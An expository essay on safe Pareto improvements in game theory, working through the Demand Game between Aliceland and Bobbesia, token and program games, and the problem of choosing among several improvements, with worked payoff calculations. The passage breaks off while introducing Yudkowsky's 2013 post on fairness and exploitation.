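# Choosing among several safe Pareto improvements

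## Bargaining failure and safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties to a conflict carry it out that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the conflict would have gone without the change. An ordinary Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off than in one particular outcome, whereas an SPI must make nobody worse off than in any outcome that might have happened. The parties can therefore accept an SPI without first agreeing on what would have happened. When several SPIs exist and the parties prefer different ones, they face a new bargaining problem, called the selection problem.

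Caspar Oesterheld came up with a first version of the idea in 2016, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London. That work stayed unpublished, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann introduced the idea to readers in a 2017 blog post as "surrogate goals". A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that a party gives its representative, hoping that threats will target that goal instead of what the party really cares about. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) then developed a formal and more general theory.

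### Two competent players, one war

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes, including lotteries over outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse.

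Oesterheld and Conitzer's running example is the Demand Game. Geologists have found oil under a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and both want to annex it. Each country's two serious options are to send its army and demand the desert, or to yield the desert and keep its army at home to deter an invasion. Each cell lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
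|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

War, at the top left, is the only outcome off the Pareto frontier. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, and in each one country demands while the other yields. Aliceland prefers one and Bobbesia the other, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

Let p be the probability a country assigns to its rival demanding. Demanding then has an expected payoff of 2 − 5p and yielding has one of 1 − p, so demanding is better when p is below 1/4. Both governments can hold such a belief and rationally demand, which leads to war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls this miscoordination, meaning that each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the strategies together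 do not form one. In a third equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/4. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff is 3/4, less than the 1 it would get if both yielded.

### Why a plain settlement may fail

The countries could try to sign a binding agreement that skips the contest and gives them (1, 1). Such agreements work well when everyone knows what would happen otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Everyone expects mutual defection, so a contract to cooperate helps both. But in the Demand Game, (1, 1) helps Aliceland only if Aliceland would have got less than 1 by default. The default is how the players or their representatives would play if they adopted no SPI, and it is hard to determine.

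Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, distinguish three difficulties. The players may have no clear idea how the game would go, or they may have clear ideas that conflict. They may also hide what they believe, since a player who claims to be sure of getting its favourite equilibrium can use that claim to argue for a better deal.

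Clashing beliefs can rule out every fixed settlement. Suppose each country is 90% sure that it would demand and the other would yield, and puts the remaining 10% on war. Each then expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 from the default. Together they expect 3, but no outcome of the game, or lottery over outcomes, is worth more than 2 in total, so no fixed settlement can give both countries what they expect from the default.

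Oesterheld and Conitzer go further and suppose that the players cannot or will not assign any probabilities to the default. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk. The assumption suits delegation. In the story, the two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions led by their representatives, Alice and Bob, because they trust the commissions' judgment above their own. A parliament that could predict how the commissions would play would have less reason to appoint them. Game theory offers little help either, because it has no generally accepted procedure for choosing among equilibria, a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call "unsolved and probably unsolvable" in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*.

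One could object that because the Demand Game is symmetric, the parliaments should expect its only symmetric equilibrium, the randomised one. The default would then be worth exactly 3/4 to each, and (1, 1) would be an improvement after all. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity and that in many games no equilibrium stands out. This is a fair defence of the general theory, but an asymmetric game would have made a more convincing case for Knightian uncertainty.

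### Replacing the war

The full Demand Game has two more actions, neither of which involves raising an army. A country can send only its leader to demand the desert, or it can make no demand. An armed country that meets an unarmed one invades it and gets 5, while the unarmed country gets −5. If both countries are unarmed, the payoffs are the same as in the table above, except that when both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. Raising an army gives a higher payoff than not raising one whatever the other side does, so by default neither commission would consider going unarmed.

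The SPI uses these neglected actions. The parliaments jointly instruct their commissions to choose only between the two unarmed options and to value a clash of leaders at −3 each, as they would have valued a war. The parliaments could, for example, pay the commissions according to those figures. The commissions now face the same strategic problem as before, with the same payoffs.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs to the countries | Payoffs the commissions act on under the SPI | Actual payoffs under the SPI |
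|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The scheme fails without the false −3. If the commissions knew that a double demand was harmless, each would do better by demanding than by yielding, whatever its rival did (1 rather than 0 if the rival demanded, 2 rather than 1 if it yielded). Both would therefore demand, and the result would always be (1, 1). A country that would have won the desert without the scheme would then be worse off for signing up. Because the commissions play as if war were still at stake, each country keeps whatever bargaining success it would have had, and the scheme changes the outcome only when there would have been war.

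The two overconfident countries from the earlier calculation can both accept this, even though their beliefs still contradict each other. Each still gives itself a 90% chance of 2, but now has a 10% chance of 1 instead of −3, so it expects 1.9 instead of 1.5. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. A lottery awards the territory, giving each side the same chance it would have had of winning the war.

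### The definition and its two assumptions

Write Γ for the original game, Γ′ for the changed one, Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ, and u for the payoffs to the original players. Then Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, some player has a positive probability of doing strictly better. Payoffs always count by the original players' own values, whatever values they have told their representatives to adopt.

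Nobody knows how likely the different values of Π(Γ) are, so Oesterheld and Conitzer derive the certainty from two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another.

The first concerns strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other available action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. Representatives never play such actions, and deleting them does not change how the representatives play the rest of the game. One can apply this repeatedly, since deleting some actions may make others strictly dominated.

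The second concerns isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair off their actions, by a matching Φ, so that every player's payoffs agree up to scale and starting point:

u_i(a) = λ_i · u′_i(Φ(a)) + c_i, with λ_i > 0,

for every outcome a and every player i. The assumption is that once the dominated actions are gone, representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically: if they would choose a in the first game, they choose Φ(a) in the second. Some games, such as Rock–Paper–Scissors, allow more than one matching, and then the assumption requires only that play follow one of them.

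In the Demand Game, the commissions would play only the armed actions, by the first assumption. The armed part of the game is isomorphic to the game in their new instructions, with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both players. Armed demand corresponds to unarmed demand, and armed yielding to unarmed yielding. By the second assumption, the commissions therefore reach the outcome that corresponds to the one they would have reached in the original game. Each outcome of the new game is at least as good for both countries as the corresponding original outcome, so the new game is an SPI, and a strict one if war had any chance of happening.

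Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss the limits of both assumptions. The first becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly, because a dominated action can then be worth choosing for its effect on the other side. The second leaves out everything about a game except its payoffs. People often coordinate by the names or history of actions, and an SPI replaces some actions with others that have different names and histories. The guarantee would fail, for example, if a commission were bolder with diplomats than with tanks, even at identical stakes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game and that one would have to carry it over along with the actions, but their formal theory leaves context out.

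They do show that the assumptions are consistent with each other. Suppose each representative has a book with one page for every kind of game without dominated actions, and a recommended action on each page. The representative deletes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the page with the isomorphic game and plays the action that matches the recommended one. Such representatives can satisfy both assumptions whichever equilibrium the books recommend, and even if the recommended actions don't form an equilibrium.

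### Token games and program games

Giving a representative false payoffs requires considerable control over how the representative thinks, and the other side has to be able to check it. A token game avoids these requirements. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) have the players write symbolic actions on slips of paper and reveal them simultaneously. The slips mean nothing in themselves, but the players have committed beforehand to translate each combination into real actions, and anyone can verify afterwards that they did.

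Their 2026 paper gives an example based on Chicken, in which two players each choose Dare or Swerve. If both Dare, each gets −9. If only one Dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both Swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 also has a dominated action, Concede, which gives Player 1 8 and Player 2 nothing. The players agree on a token version in which every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. For instance, a lone token Dare by Player 1 should give (5, 3), so the players carry out Dare and Concede for (8, 0) and Player 1 transfers 3 to Player 2. Two token Dares should give each player −2, so the players use a lottery that picks the real double Dare with probability 5/12 and the real double Swerve otherwise. The token game is isomorphic to Chicken, and none of its outcomes is worse for either player than the corresponding outcome in Chicken.

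Here the players' own payoffs must keep the structure of the original game, which limits what the players can gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in the 2025 paper that, without side payments, an isomorphic token game cannot improve a two-player game if two or more distinct payoff profiles among its undominated outcomes already lie on the Pareto frontier. The Demand Game has three such profiles, so it cannot be improved this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of token games can improve the Demand Game because it lets the representatives act on payoffs that differ from the real ones.

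The other common device is the program game, in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as input and then returns an action. It shows how players can keep to an SPI despite the temptation to cheat. If Aliceland unconditionally ordered its commission to stay unarmed, Bobbesia would send its army and collect 5 while Aliceland got −5. So Aliceland's instruction has to depend on Bobbesia's. Both can submit the same program, which tells the representative to play the SPI if the other program is identical and to demand with the army otherwise. A country that submits anything else meets an army and can get at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium in roughly this way, provided that the default gives each player, on average, at least the lowest payoff to which the others could hold it, which is 0 in the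 Demand Game.

Conditional programs can still miscoordinate, however. In an example by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. Each principal may expect the other's program to give way to one that never concedes, and so submit a program that always insists on their own preferred slot. If both do this, no meeting takes place.

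The same can happen with SPIs themselves. The Demand Game, as Oesterheld and Conitzer set it up, has only one meaningful SPI, so both parliaments know which one to write into their programs. Other games have several. If Aliceland writes one into its program and Bobbesia writes a different one into its own, the programs are not identical, so neither condition holds and, under the instruction above, both armies march. Which SPI should a player name when the other side prefers a different one?

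## How several incompatible improvements arise

A small change to the Demand Game gives it two incompatible SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer add one more action, DL′, for each country. It works like DL, the existing unarmed demand, except that if both leaders choose it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. With the payoffs used so far, Aliceland then gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0.

The parliaments can build an SPI from DL′ in the same way as from DL. Under this "annexation SPI", Aliceland gets the desert whenever the commissions would have gone to war. Bobbesia gains too, because 0 is better than −3, but it would gain more from the original "even SPI", which replaces war with (1, 1). The two SPIs differ only in what replaces war, so each country can rank them without estimating how likely war is. Aliceland prefers the annexation SPI and Bobbesia prefers the even SPI.

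### A bargaining problem over improvements

In economics, a bargaining problem consists of a set of options, the value of each option to each party, and a disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. In the selection problem, the options are the available SPIs and the disagreement point is the default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this description in their 2026 paper and value an SPI by how much a player expects to gain from it. For an SPI s and a player i, the value is

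g_i(s) = E_i[u_i(outcome under s) − u_i(default outcome)],

where E_i is the average according to player i's own beliefs. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and no SPI has a negative value for anyone, whatever they believe. The players face the selection problem when several SPIs exist and g_1 and g_2 rank them differently.

Each side can then hold out for the SPI it likes best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the value of each SPI depends on private beliefs about the default, so neither side knows exactly how much the other would gain, and a player may misstate its beliefs here too.

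The default is the disagreement point only if the players' instructions make it so. Under the instruction described earlier, two countries that name different SPIs go to war for certain. That is worse than the default, in which war was only a possibility. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open what the representatives should do when the demands differ. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an answer with what they call renegotiation programs. Such a program has two parts:

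- a default program, which is what the player would have submitted anyway;
- a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome of the game a replacement that is at least as good for both players.

When two renegotiation programs play each other, each first computes what the two default programs would do against each other. It then applies both renegotiation functions to that outcome. If the functions give the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, both play their part of the default outcome, so the players miss the improvement but do no worse than they would have by default. The functions only need to match on the default outcome that actually occurs. In the Demand Game, two countries that disagree about what should replace war lose nothing if their default programs would have avoided war.

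### When the players cannot rank two improvements, or do not care

Players with no conflict of interest can also disagree about SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a version of the Demand Game in which one SPI mostly improves on war and another mostly improves on the three peaceful outcomes. Suppose, for example, that the first SPI adds 4 to each country's payoff from war and changes nothing else, while the second adds 1 to each country's payoff from war and 1/2 to each country's payoff from every other outcome. If q is the probability of war, the first SPI is worth 4q to each country and the second is worth q + (1 − q)/2, so the first is better when q is above 1/7. A country that puts the chance of war at 1/4 will want the first, and a country that puts it at 1/16 will want the second, even though each SPI adds the same amounts to both countries' payoffs.

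A country that has not assigned a probability to war cannot rank these two SPIs. The first does better if there would have been war and the second does better otherwise, so neither is a safe improvement on the other. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper, safe improvement is only a partial order, so it can leave two options unranked. This is awkward for the theory because SPIs appeal to players who cannot or will not predict the default, and those players may need a prediction to choose among SPIs. The even SPI and the annexation SPI avoid this difficulty only because they improve on the same outcome.

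Players who are indifferent between two SPIs must still choose the same one. Three outcomes of the original Demand Game give each country a payoff of 1: both yield with their armies at home, both make no demand and raise no army, or both send only their leaders to demand the desert. Any of the three could replace war, and neither country has a reason to prefer one. But if Aliceland carries out its part of the armed outcome while Bobbesia carries out its part of an unarmed one, only Aliceland has an army, and the payoffs are 5 for Aliceland and −5 for Bobbesia. A renegotiation program therefore checks that the two countries' replacements are identical before acting on them. If the countries have no way to settle on one replacement, they may still go to war.

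### Sending war anywhere on the frontier

According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the number of SPIs that cannot be safely improved further can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even with the delegation scheme from the original Demand Game. Better coordination adds many more, because in their version of token games the players can assign a new outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to one combination of token actions without changing the others.

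Suppose the Demand Game has only its two armed actions. The players can tell their representatives to play as usual, but carry out something else whenever both choose the token for "demand". The other three outcomes are already on the Pareto frontier, so they must stay as they are. War is worth −3 to each country, so any point on the frontier improves on it. The frontier is the straight line from (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2), and a lottery can produce every point on it, so there are infinitely many SPIs instead of two.

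Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that players can reach the same range of SPIs without false payoffs if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, such as following the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. The players can then commit to replace each default outcome with a better one, and an SPI exists whenever some outcome they might reach by default is inefficient. Both schemes assume that the extra coordination does not itself change the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this assumption could fail in Chicken if a driver wins admiration for accepting a grave risk and a safety arrangement removes that risk.

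To see how much the countries would be arguing over, suppose they play the randomised equilibrium, in which war has probability 1/16 and each has an expected payoff of 3/4. If they replace war with (2, 0), Aliceland's payoff in that outcome rises from −3 to 2, which adds 5/16 to its expected payoff and brings it to 17/16. Bobbesia's rises from −3 to 0, which adds 3/16 and brings its expected payoff to 15/16.

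| War replaced by | Aliceland expects | Bobbesia expects | Aliceland's gain | Bobbesia's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 17/16 | 15/16 | 5/16 | 3/16 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| (0, 2) | 15/16 | 17/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 |

The total gain is 1/2 in every case. Each country gains at least 3/16 whichever efficient SPI they adopt, which leaves 1/8 in dispute. If they are choosing only between the even SPI and the annexation SPI, the choice changes each country's gain by just 1/16, but each loses at least 3/16 if they fail to agree on either.

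When there would have been war, a country gains between 3 and 5, so the efficient SPI it likes least gives it three fifths of the gain from its favourite. This proportion does not depend on the chance of war, but it does depend on how bad war is. If each country lost only 1/2 in a war, the gain would lie between 1/2 and 5/2, and the proportion would be only one fifth. The countries are sure to gain so much in the Demand Game because war is much worse for both of them than losing the desert peacefully.

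### The set of achievable payoffs

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the expected payoffs the players can reach through SPIs of this kind always form a convex polygon. Part of the reason is that if two SPIs each improve on every default outcome, a lottery between them does too, so every point between two achievable points is also achievable. For the Demand Game played with these probabilities, the polygon is a triangle with corners at (3/4, 3/4), (17/16, 15/16) and (15/16, 17/16). The first corner is the disagreement point, and the countries bargain over the edge between the other two.

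In a two-player game, the most lopsided way to improve on the default is to keep one player's payoff the same in every outcome and give the whole gain to the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 15 describes when such a division is safe. For each player, it uses a straight line between two points on the frontier, one giving that player their worst default payoff and the other their best. For Player 1's line, the players take each default outcome and raise Player 2's payoff until the outcome reaches the line, while Player 1's payoff stays fixed. Player 1's expected payoff therefore stays the same, and Player 2 gets the whole gain. Because the line is straight, the average of the new outcomes also lies on it. For Player 2's line, the roles are reversed.

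The theorem then covers two situations:

- Some feasible result is at least as good for both players as every possible default outcome. The players can then safely reach any improvement on their expected default payoffs that lies on or below either line. They can also reach any improvement on or below the part of the frontier that beats every default outcome, since they can simply agree on one point there.
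- No feasible result beats every default outcome. The theorem then guarantees a safe route only to improvements that lie on or below both lines.

Players may disagree over the entire gain from an SPI. Suppose the default is (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal probability, so each player expects 1, and the frontier is the straight line from (0, 6) to (6, 0). The players could replace (0, 2) with (0, 6) and (2, 0) with (2, 4), so that Player 1 still expects 1 and Player 2 expects 5. The reverse arrangement gives expected payoffs of (5, 1). Replacing both outcomes with (3, 3) is also an SPI. SPIs can reach every point on the frontier between (1, 5) and (5, 1) in expectation. The total gain is 4, and either player might get none of it.

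When no feasible result beats every default outcome, requiring safety can rule out good settlements. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the default may be (4, 0) or (0, 4), and a pair of dominated actions would give (3, 3). If the two default outcomes are equally likely and nothing else can happen, each player expects 2, so a guaranteed (3, 3) would be better for both. But (4, 0) and (0, 4) lie on the Pareto frontier, and an SPI must leave such outcomes unchanged, so no SPI improves on this default.

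The Demand Game has the same feature, because no feasible result gives both countries the 2 that each gets when it demands alone. With the probabilities used above, some Pareto improvements on the expected default payoffs are not equivalent to any SPI, although Oesterheld and Conitzer say that every such improvement is equivalent to one. For example, a settlement worth (5/4, 3/4) is feasible and makes neither country worse off in expectation, but no SPI in the two-action game can give Aliceland more than 17/16, since only the war outcome can change. The theorem's construction requires a point on the frontier where a country gets its worst default payoff, −3, and this frontier has none.

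Restricting the countries to safe improvements makes the selection problem milder here. If they agreed on these probabilities and bargained over an ordinary settlement, either might get anything from 3/4 to 5/4, so one of them might gain nothing. With SPIs, each would get between 15/16 and 17/16.

### A game with one best improvement

The players in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Asymmetric Chicken have nothing to disagree about, although only one of them benefits from the SPI. As in their other version of Chicken, the token game allows side payments, and each player's token payoffs must be a rescaled and shifted version of their original payoffs. Each cell lists the original payoffs, then the payoffs under the SPI, with Player 1's first.

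| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | (−9, −9) → (−6, −9) | (6, 1) → (6, 1) |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | (1, 5) → (2, 5) | (3, 3) → (3.6, 3) |

Every payoff v of Player 1 becomes 0.8v + 1.2, and Player 2's payoffs do not change. For example, the players produce (2, 5) by carrying out the outcome worth (6, 1) and having Player 1 pay 4 to Player 2.

No other SPI of this kind is better for either player at any outcome. The highest total payoff is 7, at (6, 1), so neither player can gain there without the other losing, and both payoffs must stay fixed. Player 2's fixed payoff of 1 lies between a worse payoff of −9 and better ones of 3 and 5. Any rescaling that keeps 1 fixed and changes the other payoffs would lower some of them, so Player 2's payoffs cannot change. Player 2 therefore keeps 5 at (1, 5), and since the total cannot exceed 7, Player 1 can get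 at most 2 there. Keeping Player 1's payoff of 6 and raising the payoff of 1 to 2 determines the rest of Player 1's payoffs.

Player 1 wants this SPI and Player 2 is indifferent, so their rankings do not conflict, but Player 2 has no reason to agree to it. Player 1 cannot give Player 2 a reason by offering a flat fee, because paying it would leave Player 1 with less than 6 in the outcome that gave 6 by default, and the arrangement would no longer be safe.

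If the same two players could use Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games, they could replace only the crash, and both would gain whenever they would otherwise have crashed. They could replace it with either (6, 1) or (1, 5), so they would again want different SPIs.

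## Demanding an improvement or accepting the other side's

A player can avoid a clash over SPIs by not naming one of its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that it is difficult to decide which SPI to demand, but argue that players can benefit from SPIs without solving this problem. A player can submit a "dove-ish" instruction, such as one that accepts any SPI the other side demands, provided that the SPI can't be safely improved further. If Bobbesia submits this instruction and Aliceland demands that (2, 0) replace war, Bobbesia gets 0, which is still better for it than war.

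The proviso rules out demands that waste part of the benefit. For example, a lottery could replace war with (2, 0) half the time and let the war go ahead otherwise. This is an SPI, but it leaves half of the wars in place. Aliceland probably wouldn't ask for this lottery if it knew of a better SPI, but in a complicated game it might not have found one.

An accepting player must therefore be able to check the other side's demand. This is easy with Oesterheld and Conitzer's token games, because a standard linear program shows whether each replacement outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. It may be hard when the players can only restrict their representatives' actions and change their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game, and checking the proviso looks like a similar problem.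 Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for such SPIs in games with up to nine actions per player in an acceptable time, so small games are manageable.

### What an accepting player gets

A player who accepts the other side's SPI doesn't need to know how likely war is, so accepting suits the country in the earlier example that could not rank two SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that in many cases every SPI that meets the proviso benefits all the players, because the best SPIs in games like the Demand Game remove the conflict outcome.

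Accepting the other side's favourite SPI sometimes gains a player little or nothing. In the earlier example with a frontier from (0, 6) to (6, 0), a player who does so gains nothing on average. The accepting side does unusually well in the Demand Game, where it keeps three fifths of the most it could have gained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated games at random and looked at those in which the players wanted different SPIs. With their token games, a player kept on average only about 15% of its largest possible gain if the other side's favourite was chosen.

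Oesterheld and Conitzer mention two gaps in footnotes. Players may demand different SPIs, in which case renegotiation programs return to the default (footnote 19). An accepting instruction must also specify what happens if all the players submit one, since nobody has then named an SPI to accept (footnote 20). Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this second gap "a lesser problem" and do not pursue it. This seems right for two players, because each is willing to take any efficient SPI and they only need a shared rule for picking one, such as using the even SPI or tossing a coin between their favourites. Three or more players face a further problem, since two of them may demand different SPIs and a third cannot accept both.

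### The choice as a game

Accepting the other side's improvement is better than failing to agree, but demanding one's own may be better still. Modeling the choice as a game shows when it is. The calculations below use Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs but do not come from their paper.

Suppose the commissions play the randomised equilibrium, so war has probability 1/16 and the default is worth 3/4 to each country. Each parliament either demands its favourite efficient SPI or accepts whatever the other demands. The default stands if both demand, and (1, 1) replaces war if both accept.

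| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | 3/4, 3/4 | 17/16, 15/16 |
| **Aliceland accepts** | 15/16, 17/16 | 1, 1 |

This is the armed part of the Demand Game with smaller stakes. A payoff of x in that game becomes (15 + x)/16 here, so −3 becomes 3/4 and 2 becomes 17/16. The stakes are one sixteenth as large because the choice of SPI only matters when there would have been war. In that case, the countries get the original payoffs: −3 each if both demand, 2 and 0 if only one does, and 1 each if both accept.

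Let q be the probability that the other country demands its favourite SPI. Demanding is worth (17 − 5q)/16 and accepting is worth (16 − q)/16. Demanding is better when q is below 1/4, the same threshold as for demanding the desert. There are again two equilibria in which one country demands and the other gives way, and a third in which each demands with probability 1/4.

In this third equilibrium, both countries demand their favourite SPI one time in sixteen, and the chance of war falls from 1/16 to 1/256. Each country's expected payoff rises to 63/64, so each keeps 15/16 of the 1/4 gain it would have had from the even SPI, even though they sometimes fail to agree.

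The threshold of 1/4 doesn't depend on how likely war is. If war has probability w, and a country can learn nothing about q from this, demanding is worth w(1 − 4q) more than accepting, which is positive whenever q is below 1/4. So a country can make this choice without any idea how likely war is, but it needs some idea of what the other parliament will do. Predicting that may be no easier than predicting what the other country's commission will do, a difficulty SPIs were supposed to avoid.

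These incentives depend on the answers to the questions in the two footnotes. Suppose the countries use the strict instruction from the first section, under which both armies march unless the two programs agree. A double demand then gives each country −3 for certain instead of 3/4 on average, so demanding is worthwhile only if q is below 1/64. If each country demands with that probability, the chance of war is 1/4096, lower than with the milder rule. But two countries that misjudge each other go to war every time, compared with one time in sixteen under the milder rule.

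The rule for what happens when both countries accept can hurt the side it favours. Suppose that (2, 0) replaces war when both accept. If Bobbesia accepts, Aliceland gets 17/16 whether it demands or accepts. If Bobbesia demands, Aliceland gets 15/16 by accepting and only 3/4 by demanding. Aliceland therefore has no reason to demand. If Bobbesia sees this, it will demand its own favourite, and (0, 2) will replace war. Aliceland would have done better with a rule that split the benefit evenly, as long as both countries then accepted.

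### An SPI on the choice of SPI

Since the choice between demanding and accepting has the same form as the Demand Game, the countries could apply an SPI to that choice too. If both demanded their favourite SPI, they would get another chance to agree on what should replace war before returning to the default. They could disagree again in this second round, and then add a third round.

This only works if whoever chooses in each round does so as if a double demand still led to the default. The original SPI had a similar requirement, since the commissions had to treat a clash of leaders as a war. Suppose instead that Aliceland considers the next round and expects both countries to play the randomised equilibrium there. In the case where there would have been war, a double demand now leads to a round worth 3/4 to each country. That is better than the 0 Aliceland gets by accepting Bobbesia's demand,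 and demanding is also better if Bobbesia accepts. So both countries would demand in every round except the last, and the earlier rounds would achieve nothing.

If the countries do choose in the required way, and each demands with probability 1/4 in every round regardless of what it did before, the chance of war falls quickly as rounds of SPI selection are added. War then happens only if both countries demand in the original game and in every later round. Its probability is 1/256 with one round of SPI selection and 1/4096 with two. War gives each country 4 less than an even share of any other outcome, so each country's expected payoff is 1 minus four times the probability of war. This payoff rises from 3/4 by default to 63/64 with one round and 1023/1024 with two. On these assumptions, the selection problem hardly reduces the countries' expected payoffs.

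The demands probably wouldn't be independent, though. There is only a war to replace if both sides have demanded the desert, and a side that did so may also tend to demand its favourite SPI. The table shows the chance of war for different degrees of persistence, assuming that after both sides have made a demand, each decides separately whether to demand again.

| Chance that a side demands again | War with no SPI | With one round of selection | With two rounds |
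|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (independent demands) | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/4096 |
| 3/4 | 1/16 | 9/256 | 81/4096 |
| 1 (the same players always demand) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Two rounds still remove about two thirds of the wars in the middle row, but no number of rounds removes any in the bottom row. DiGiovanni and colleagues also find that when players may be wrong about each other, repeated renegotiation may fail to raise them above the lowest payoffs they would get in any efficient outcome.

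The theory of SPIs gives some reason to take the bottom row seriously. Suppose that the parliaments leave the choice of SPI to the same commissions that would have decided whether to demand the desert. Where there would have been war, the two choices are isomorphic games. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically, and this assumption is what makes an SPI safe. It also implies that commissions that would both have demanded the desert will both demand their favourite SPI, so they will fail to agree on an SPI in exactly the cases where they need one.

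This depends on where the randomness in the commissions' play comes from. Oesterheld and Conitzer's imaginary representatives follow a book that recommends an action for each kind of game. If the printer chose that action at random once, the representatives will find the same recommendation every time they look up that kind of game. But Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a book meant for repeated use could contain a sequence of random actions. A representative could then take a new action from the sequence in each round, which would give the independent demands of the top row.

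A country that expects its rival to keep demanding has good reason to accept. Its choice of SPI only matters if its rival has demanded the desert, so it should ask how likely such a rival is to demand the rival's own favourite SPI too. If the rival is certain to do so, the country gets 0 by accepting and −3 by demanding. Two countries that understand their situation would therefore not both keep demanding. They might if each expected the other to give way, or if they had handed the decision to representatives who didn't reason like this.

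A country that is certain its rival will yield the desert expects no war, so it believes that the choice of replacement will never matter and that it loses nothing by accepting any SPI. If both countries are certain that the other will yield, both send their armies, and without an SPI there is a war. But if both also accept any SPI, because they expect to lose nothing by it, something better replaces that war. DiGiovanni and colleagues similarly assume that players prefer to renegotiate when doing so leaves their expected payoff unchanged.

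A country that is only nearly certain of avoiding war is no longer indifferent between demanding and accepting. One of the overconfident countries from the first section put the chance of war at 10%. By its own estimate, demanding is worth 0.1 × (1 − 4q) more than accepting, where q is now the probability that a rival that has demanded the desert also demands its favourite SPI. Demanding is better by 0.1 if the rival is sure to give way on the SPI, and worse by 0.3 if the rival is sure to demand its own. These amounts are small because the country thinks war is unlikely, but its choice still depends on what it believes q to be.

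### Resisting unfair demands

If Bobbesia is known to accept every efficient SPI, Aliceland has a reason to demand the one it likes best. Aliceland gets 17/16 by demanding it and only 1 if both sides accept. Bobbesia then gets 1/16 less than under the even SPI, but still 3/16 more than by default. The accepting side has more reason to resist when it keeps a smaller share of the possible gain, as it does in many of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games.

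DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a related worry, that players might refuse improvements to avoid losing bargaining power. They prove that a player does at least as well by adding some renegotiation function to its default program as by leaving the program unchanged. The proof assumes that the other side does not punish the addition, meaning that if renegotiation fails, the other program responds as it would have to the default program alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues think punishment would be odd, because the renegotiation program behaves just like its default when renegotiation fails.

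This is a good argument for being open to some improvements, but not for accepting every improvement the other side may demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues say that their own proposal for the selection problem, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's compliant instruction, doesn't require this. The assumption also rules out that Aliceland demands the desert more often because it knows Bobbesia will agree to a harmless replacement for war.

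Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* describes a compromise between accepting every offer and refusing every unfair one. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, credits the idea to a workshop there. In his example, two agents that know each other's source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma four times. They get (8, 8) if both always defect and (12, 12) if both always cooperate.

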